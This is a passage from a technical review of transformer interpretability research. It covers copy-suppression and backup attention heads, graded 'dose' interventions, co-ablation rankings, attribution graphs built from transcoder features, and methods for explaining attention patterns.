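But the order doesn't show that copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce the same order. Unlike head 10.7, their head suppresses the wrong name and so helps with the task. They did not test whether an earlier prediction of "John" triggers it.

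### Suppressive heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention-weight test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative direct attributions on IOI. The test uses no IOI prompts, so this match suggests that copy suppression also causes the negative scores in this model.

Researchers studying induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens had also seen heads in large models that attend to the same token as an induction head but lower its logit. They named these "anti-copying prefix search" heads, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

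Across several model families, heads that suppressed the correct name in IOI also tended to be anti-induction heads, and in GPT-2 Small head 10.7 scored highest on both measures. Copy suppression would explain this overlap. Induction heads predict a token already in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses it, whether it is a name or a random string.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" in a different sense, for heads that help predict the token before the matching one, which involves no suppression.

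Suppression also seems to help models process negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified heads in Gemma 3-12B that help change an answer when a prompt is negated. For head 31.13, the researchers restored what it had drawn from the answer tokens in the prompt without the negation. This raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats, making it about 14% more probable, but lowered the new answer's by only 0.028 nats. In one example, the head suppressed variants of "Red" but promoted words related to black, although the model's new answer was "Blue". Different heads may therefore reject the old answer and choose the new one.

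Gao and Gao found a larger group in Qwen3-4B, in their sentence-labelling task. These 24 heads, which they call brakes, write against whichever label appeared most recently. Ablating all of them raised the correct label's average lead by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

By that measure the negative heads only do harm, but without them the model leans towards whichever label came last, because the heads that retrieve labels favour recent examples. Averaging the score over many orderings of the examples hides this benefit, much as the IOI score hides how head 10.7 helps on ordinary text.

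Brakes can also be hard to find by ablating one head at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated each of the 288 heads in the later layers separately, and no single ablation changed the lead by more than 0.12 nats. Ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the lead by 1.90 nats.

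## Is compensation triggered by ablation or already present?

Head 10.7 offsets the loss of the name movers without doing anything new, because it has less to suppress. Backup name movers seem different, since their name implies that they become active only after another head fails. Which measure is fairer, direct attribution or the loss from ablation, depends on whether later components became active after the ablation or were already suppressing the answer.

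A single deletion can't distinguish the two. Suppose a later head contributes 0.1 to the logit difference in the normal run and 0.5 after an earlier head is gone. At least two rules fit:

| Earlier head's signal remaining | Contribution if the response is gradual | Contribution if the head switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
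| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary ablation study measures only the first and last rows. Distinguishing the rules requires weakening the signal by degrees.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, a hypothesis under which compensation needs no special mechanism. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the error in that guess. Several heads in different layers may be able to make the same correction. In IOI, an early component might write a signal that the answer should be a name. The first head able to supply the name does so, and probably also writes a signal that the name has been supplied. Ablating that head removes the second signal, so a later head supplies the name by the same rule it always follows.

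Some heads write less when their own output is already in their input. Rushing and Nanda took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, added it to the head's input and ran the model again. The head's direct effect shrank, and it shrank further when they added three or five times the original output. Other heads wrote more, and some showed a mixture of the two.

The backup name movers sometimes move names on general text without any ablation, so they don't need ablation to become active. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers read, they began moving names on IOI too. But this is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between, so it doesn't show which of those components had been suppressing the backups.

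Other evidence counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Previous token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Circuits with several dependent steps, such as the route through the S-inhibition heads, would also be hard to repeat at every layer. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

They also warn against assuming that compensation is purposeful. They first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, then found that some of the repair came from the normalization scale. Other cases may also be side effects of putting the model into states that never occur in training.

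### Changing a signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues used a graded change instead of deletion. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. The score was the average logit of the right answer's spellings (such as "true" and "True") minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings.

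In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for much of the judgement. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's lead for the right answer.

If the core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, a *dose* $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

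A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the neuron's activation on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, where it no longer indicates which statement the model was given.

Standard ablations also apply doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $a(\lambda) = 2+\lambda$. Replacing it with an average of 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is further toward "false" than the false statement's own dose of −1. A replacement from another true statement may give a dose near +1 and change almost nothing. When the two activations are close together, even mean ablation can give an extreme dose, and on some pairs it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

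Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism because of the variation they saw between tokens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. Different doses might explain some of that variation, but Rushing and Nanda took their replacements from general text, where a prompt has no single opposite, and nobody has measured the doses in that setting.

### Measuring a later component inside the altered model

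The next step is to see how a later part of the model responds to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues studied "directions", each a fixed output vector multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. A single neuron is the simplest example, and others are parts of an attention head's or MLP's output.

They first set the core to a dose. Then, in this altered model, they replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose. The direction's contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is how much this replacement reduces the lead for the right answer. It is positive if the direction was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it. Components after the direction can respond to the replacement, so this is a total effect, not a direct attribution.

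Between doses of +1 and −1, they fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements, so the intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes using information from elsewhere. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much the direction's contribution depends on the core. They call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

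Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, has an intercept of about −0.40 and a slope of about −0.40 on true statements. The line puts its contribution at −0.80 in the normal run, −0.40 when the core carries no information about the answer, and zero when the core indicates the wrong answer. Removing the core's signal therefore halves the neuron's opposition but doesn't make the neuron a substitute.

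### What the directions did

Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions from the weights alone, picking output vectors that strongly raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity. The words a vector promotes don't show when the direction is active or whether its effect helps, and many of these directions contributed nothing to the judgement or worked against it. Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, for example, raises the logit of "wrong", but in the normal run it reduced the lead for the right answer on false statements (by 0.72) as well as true ones (by 1.42).

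Of the 81 directions that came after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, a ratio that applies only to directions chosen in this way. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

The test behind the count of 68 checked only whether a direction's slope was zero, so it doesn't show that all 68 respond in a straight line. A component that switched on halfway could also have passed. To examine the shape of the response, the researchers fitted a line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested two further doses, +½ and −½. The line explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model, and its typical error was 9% of a direction's range.

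These new doses lie between the ones used for the fit, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. A curve with a squared term left about a sixth as much error as the straight line, so the true responses bend slightly. The results are good evidence against a sharp switch in most of the strongly responding directions, but they don't show that the responses are exactly linear. Below a dose of −1, the responses usually level off and the line no longer fits.

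A few directions may behave more like switches. The two in Llama that failed the slope test stayed near zero down to a dose of −1 and began supporting the right answer only at −5. Their effects were tiny, at most about 0.03, and no ordinary statement would give the core such an extreme activation. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that have almost no link to the core in the normal run and become active only after an ablation.

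The weights are separate evidence that the links exist before anyone intervenes. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment doesn't show a slope's sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the normal run about as well as it predicts steepness.

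These results all come from one task with one answer position, so the researchers repeated the experiment on IOI, where other people had chosen the model, task and heads.

### Testing the dose law on name movers

In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each prompt with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the core. Seven of them fit the line, all with negative slopes, this time under a test that also rejected strongly curved responses.

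Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.13. Two other backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.

The remaining head, 11.10, which is the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It partly depends on head 10.7, which was also changing with the dose. When the researchers applied the dose to head 10.7 as well, head 11.10 responded linearly, and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. A head's response can therefore look irregular because an intermediate head is also responding.

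These fits depend heavily on the measurement from the normal run. Without it, two of the ten heads no longer pass the significance test, and head 8.10, which comes before the core and can't be affected by it, starts to pass.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the "backup" behaviour in IOI is the release of opposition already present in the normal model. That describes head 10.7 well, but "opposition" is misleading for the backups, because a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A head with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of −0.2 contributes 0.1 in the normal run and 0.3 at a dose of 0, so it never opposes the answer.

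The documented backups fit this description as a group, because Gong and colleagues found that they help somewhat in the normal run and more when the name movers are removed.

### Why the normalization estimates differ

Changes in the final normalization scale might also produce apparent compensation. Ahmad and colleagues examined one neuron in each of three models and calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. That maximum occurred at a dose of −7, far outside the normal range, and between +1 and −1 the maximum was 0.6%. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. These neurons also switched from opposition to support as the dose fell, which rescaling can't explain because multiplying a contribution by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

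Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect, whereas the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution.

The interventions differ too. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another one instead of deleting it, and this doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deletion usually does. At a dose of −1, the change in scale multiplied everything by between 0.99 and 1.08.

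Rescaling also changes the result less in Ahmad and colleagues' calculation. In the earlier deletion example, a ratio of 1.02 added 0.30 to a logit of 15. Ahmad and colleagues compare two runs of the same altered model, so an addition like this mostly cancels, and only the later neuron's contribution matters. If that contribution is −2, the same ratio changes it by −0.04.

They acknowledge that their check doesn't carry over to deletions. Gong and colleagues did test a deletion, removing the three name movers while holding the divisor of every normalization layer at its value from the normal run. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth of the growth in this case.

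### Testing heads after the main heads are gone

Gong and colleagues' ranking by growth in ablation effect comes from a method they call conditional co-ablation, which works for any known group of main heads. Let $z$ be the logits in the normal run, $z_P$ the logits without the known group $P$, and $z_u$ the logits without head $u$. The head's score is

$$\text{score}_u = V(z_P - z_{P+u}) - V(z - z_u)$$

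where $z_{P+u}$ are the logits with both the group and the head removed. $V$ measures the size of a change as its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability:

$$V(d) = \sum_w p(w)\,(d_w-\bar d)^2$$

Here $\bar d$ is the probability-weighted average change. Shifting every logit equally gives zero, so this measure avoids the problem with raw logits. The first term of the score is the head's effect without the group, and the second is its effect in the normal model, so their difference is how much the effect grows when the group is removed.

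For IOI, the group was the three name movers. The researchers ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight documented backups fell. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Ranking | AUC | Backups in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the normal model | 0.60 | 0 |
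| Effect of ablating it after removing the name movers | 0.76 | 3 |
| Growth from the first effect to the second | 0.94 | about 6 |

The second ranking still includes heads that matter for unrelated reasons, and the subtraction removes those. Even so, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, so an AUC of 0.94 doesn't mean that the top-ranked heads are all backups.

Ordinary ablation also scored low partly because these experiments set outputs to zero. With mean ablation, the AUC for ablating heads in the normal model rose to 0.75, and the AUC for growth rose to 0.97.

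Gong and colleagues checked whether the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. Repeating the method with the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, so general damage to the model doesn't reveal the backups.

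Evidence from other tasks is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the score usually agreed with a separate measure of which heads carried out the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A researcher also has to supply the group of main heads for the method to work.

### Backups are not completely dormant

Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant", but their measurements show activity in the normal model. The backups put an average of 19% of their attention on the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone separates backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.96. Backups that are hard to find by measuring their importance are therefore fairly easy to find by looking for heads that behave like name movers.

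The test could be circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, and a method that does the same might be expected to find them again. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the normal model to build a second list, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little directly. Three of the five heads they found were documented backups. Growth in ablation effect identified the five with an AUC of 0.98, while ordinary ablation did worse than guessing, at 0.44.

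### Do the two studies conflict?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that removal releases something already present, while Gong and colleagues describe backups that removal activates. Their measurements are easier to reconcile than their descriptions. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually, by scaling down their outputs, and measured how much the logit difference then fell when they ablated one more head:

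| Share of name movers' output removed | Average further loss from ablating a backup | Average further loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' importance more than doubled, rising in almost equal steps. The increase shows no sign of a threshold, although averaging over eight heads could hide individual heads that switch on at different points.

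A straight line doesn't rule out a backup role either. Gong and colleagues use a simple model to prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the normal run. If $q$ is the strength of the main heads' signal and $b$ is the backup's activation, the output is

$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

In the normal run $q=1$, so removing the backup changes nothing. When the main heads are removed, $q=0$ and the backup supplies the whole answer. Their proof uses only these two values, but if $q$ can vary between them and $b=1$, the backup contributes $1-q$, which is a straight line with a slope of −1. A perfect backup would therefore follow the dose law and count as a counterweight, even though it never opposes the answer.

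Separating the two roles requires both the slope and the contribution in the normal run, which is negative for head 10.7 and positive for the backups as a group.

The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, its slope was only −0.012, within two standard errors of zero. The extra name mover that Gong and colleagues removed, 10.0, is in the same layer as head 10.6, so it can't explain the difference.

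One possible explanation is that the two interventions remove different information. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write but keeps whatever their outputs have in common on the two prompts. Deleting the outputs also removes this shared part. If head 10.6 responds to whether a name has already been supplied, regardless of which name, only the deletion would affect it. This would fit both iterative inference and McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backups still respond when the change along the "Mary" direction is left out. Scaling down the shared part while keeping the difference between the names would test this explanation directly.

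## Attribution to learned features in replacement models

If a name mover's output carries two signals, scoring or ablating the whole head treats them as one. Neurons have the same problem, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says this is likely because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons. A neuron's direct attribution can therefore be exact but hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* makes the same criticism of attention heads, and builds its explanations from learned features instead.

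### A feature's direct attribution

Researchers find features by training a second network on the original model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large collection of vectors and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each learned vector is a feature's decoder vector, and its weight on the current input is the feature's activation. Most features have zero activation on any given input, and the rest often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital". A transcoder is similar, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace the MLP's computation as well as its result.

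With either method, one can write an MLP's output as

$$m = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Projecting each term as usual gives

$$\frac{m\cdot\tilde u}{S} = \sum_i \frac{a_i\,(d_i\cdot\tilde u)}{S} + \frac{b\cdot\tilde u}{S} + \frac{\varepsilon\cdot\tilde u}{S}$$

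A feature's direct attribution has the same form as a neuron's, but the sum also includes an error term, which keeps it exact but has no interpretation. In the four-entry worked example, the MLP wrote $(1,0,1,0)$ and contributed +0.33. Suppose one feature has activation 2 and decoder vector $(1,0,0,0)$, and another has activation 1 and decoder vector $(-0.7,0,0.8,0)$. Together they write $(1.3,0,0.8,0)$, so the error is $(-0.3,0,0.2,0)$. The two features contribute +0.67 and −0.23, and the error contributes −0.10. The error vector is about a quarter as long as the MLP's output, but its contribution is almost a third as large as the MLP's.

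Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A concept's contribution may therefore be split among many features with small scores, so the team groups similar features by hand before interpreting them.

Splitting also affects ablation. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, probably because related features remained. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested ablation on IOI, using SAE features in layer 9 of GPT-2 that respond to particular names. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when the answer was the name it responds to, and hardly changed it on other prompts. Ablating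 fifteen features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still predicted the right name 98.4% of the time.

The study concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it. But the second result averages over all prompts, including any whose answer none of the fifteen features promotes. If one of the features promoted the answer in just over half of the prompts, a loss of 0.67 on those would produce the whole drop of 0.38 without any compensation. A fairer test of necessity would remove, for each prompt, every feature that promotes its answer.

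### Following a feature through later layers

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that tracing a feature's effect through later MLPs is difficult because an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoder features avoid this problem by replacing the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For each prompt, they built a "local replacement model" that replaces the MLPs with features and adds back the reconstruction errors as constants. It also freezes every attention pattern and normalization divisor, including those inside the network, at their values from the original model's run. Its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly. Without the added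 errors and the freezing, their best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation function, which sets the feature to zero if its input is below a threshold. A feature's input is therefore a sum of separate contributions. If the source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to a target $t$ is

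$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ collects all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge. The targets include logits, for which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, subtract the mean unembedding direction, so the graph explains a centred logit.

These edges cover more than direct logit attribution because they include paths through attention heads, which are linear when their attention patterns are frozen. A feature at an earlier position can therefore have a direct edge to the logit even though its direct logit attribution is zero.

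The indirect effect along a route is the starting feature's activation multiplied by the weights along that route. Suppose feature A has activation 4, a weight of 0.1 to the logit and a weight of 0.5 to feature B. B has activation 3, of which A supplies 2, and a weight of 0.6 to the logit. A's direct effect is $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and its route through B adds $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. Deleting A would lower the logit by 1.6 as long as B stayed above its threshold. If the deletion switched B off, the logit would fall by 2.2, because B's full contribution of $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ would be lost along with A's direct effect.

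To rank features, Ameisen and colleagues add up routes of every length, but with unsigned weights. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each target so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term counts single edges, the second counts two-step routes, and so on. Ignoring signs makes this a measure of how much a feature is involved, which isn't the same as its total effect. In the example, if A and B are the logit's only inputs, reversing the sign of B's weight changes the result as follows:

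| B's effect on the logit | A's direct edge | A's route through B | Signed total | A's influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.6 | 0.73 |
| Lowers it | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.73 |

A feature can therefore have a high influence score but a total effect near zero, as in erasure. The signed edges can be used to distinguish this case from one where the total effect is large.

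The graph omits some indirect effects, including those a feature has by changing where a head attends or by changing a normalization divisor. It also contains only the features that were active in the normal run. Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive components could become active after a perturbation and dampen its effect, and a graph of the normal run would not show this.

### Perturbing features in the original model

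A graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" activate features that promote a D or an A in the right place, and these activate others that promote "DAG". Suppressing the features for either word weakened the later features that the graph connects to that word.

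One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sum 36+59. The attribution graph has one set of routes for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but using the last digit of 9+9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest.

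These case studies test the direction of each effect more than its size. The researchers usually set features to the negative of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. One group of features had to be set to −5 times its normal activation before the effect was clear. The researchers suspect that such strong perturbations are necessary because the features capture each mechanism only partly. For each group, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the logit.

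In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature separately and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The influence score predicted the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit and then its activation. This favours including indirect routes. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second feature's activation.

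Part of that agreement is close to guaranteed because the researchers froze attention in the original model too, and with attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear in both models. The comparison is more informative about whether the effect then spreads to further features as predicted. But the ablation procedure also held the MLPs' outputs fixed over a few layers, which blocked some of those further effects.

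Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models' internal responses to the same perturbation. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, the same error as between two vectors of equal length at that angle. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, in size even more than in direction, so short routes in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones. They suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause the errors in size.

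Some graphs contain too little information to make a prediction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors. The graph showed the refusal features but not what had activated them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested direct and indirect effects separately in the Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an" because it is going to write "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely on examples the models had got right, and multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely on examples the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on examples that required "a", the more common article.

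When the interventions were repeated with all the other features frozen, zeroing the planning features did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the benefit had come through the intermediate features, so ranking features by direct attribution to "an" would have undervalued the planning features that determined the choice.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applied the pairwise test to an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, comparing predicted influence with single-feature ablations for the top 30 features of each target. It reports accuracy comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues, although the two ablation tests differ. Its graphs, like those for language models, don't explain how attention patterns form.

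### Transcoders that take shortcuts

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose algorithm is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, $a$ to $d$, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second layer combines the results.

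According to a longer write-up of the same work, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Deleting the second layer's only neuron destroys the real network's answer, but the transcoder's graph shows nothing in that layer. Ordinary per-layer transcoders, which write only to the layer they replace, recovered the second step.

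The training objective encourages the shortcut because it penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so writing equally to $N$ layers incurs about $\sqrt N$ times the penalty of writing to one. Using a separate feature for each layer would incur about $N$ times the penalty.

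A feature's direct effect depends on which replacement the researcher trained. In the toy network, the inputs affect the answer only through the intermediate comparisons, but the cross-layer graph shows a single step from inputs to answer. Similarly, in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top logit came from features in the first two layers when cross-layer transcoders were used, while with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth.

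The two kinds also suggested different explanations for how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which help predict "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and looked like pure memorization. The suppression results show that the general features can affect the prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know Gemma's true algorithm and that the cross-layer account could be right here.

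Cross-layer transcoders have an advantage when several layers only strengthen the same signal. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. Such repetition is hard to distinguish from a computation with separate steps. The write-up recommends blocking the connection between two layers in the original model, which should stop the model from producing the answer only if the second layer needs what the first one computed.

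Per-layer transcoders can also learn shortcuts. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that point, although the original layer treats it like any other. Training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs largely fixed the problem in this example.

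### Explaining where heads attend

Frozen attention is a more basic limitation, because even a perfect transcoder would not remove it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

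In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) try to recover such effects without learned features. They send the answer's unembedding direction backwards through the network, including through the queries and keys that determine attention. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, but it has to approximate the softmax in each head, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

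Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead split the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both. If features $i$ are active at the query position and features $j$ at the key position, the score is

$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms involving biases and errors}$$

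Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to find out which heads' scores need explaining.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to features at the earlier "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed these features only from the calculation of where the heads attend, without changing what the heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. On a multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the correct option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

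With this method, the researchers also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour back to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

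Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of chains of attention heads. To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single layer. But SAEs don't replace the MLPs between them, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear, and the edges may hold only for small changes on the prompt being studied.

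The number of terms also grows quickly, since with 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by training the model further to attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. As with the models without LayerNorm, though, the explanation applies to an altered model.

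A large term in a head's attention score may not affect the attention pattern, because adding the same amount to the score for every position leaves the pattern unchanged. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which splits attention scores using a related kind of learned feature, found that the part depending on the query and the average key was usually nearly uniform across positions, so it mostly cancelled. Subtracting one position's score from another's would remove such terms, much as a logit difference removes terms shared by two tokens. Kamath and colleagues list the terms for every position but have no automatic way to find the ones that make a head attend to one position over another.

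Later heads can also compensate for a change in attention. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been attending to "Sally" in place of the altered ones, as in the Hydra effect. The 20-prompt tests of attribution graphs froze every attention pattern, so they couldn't have detected this kind of compensation.
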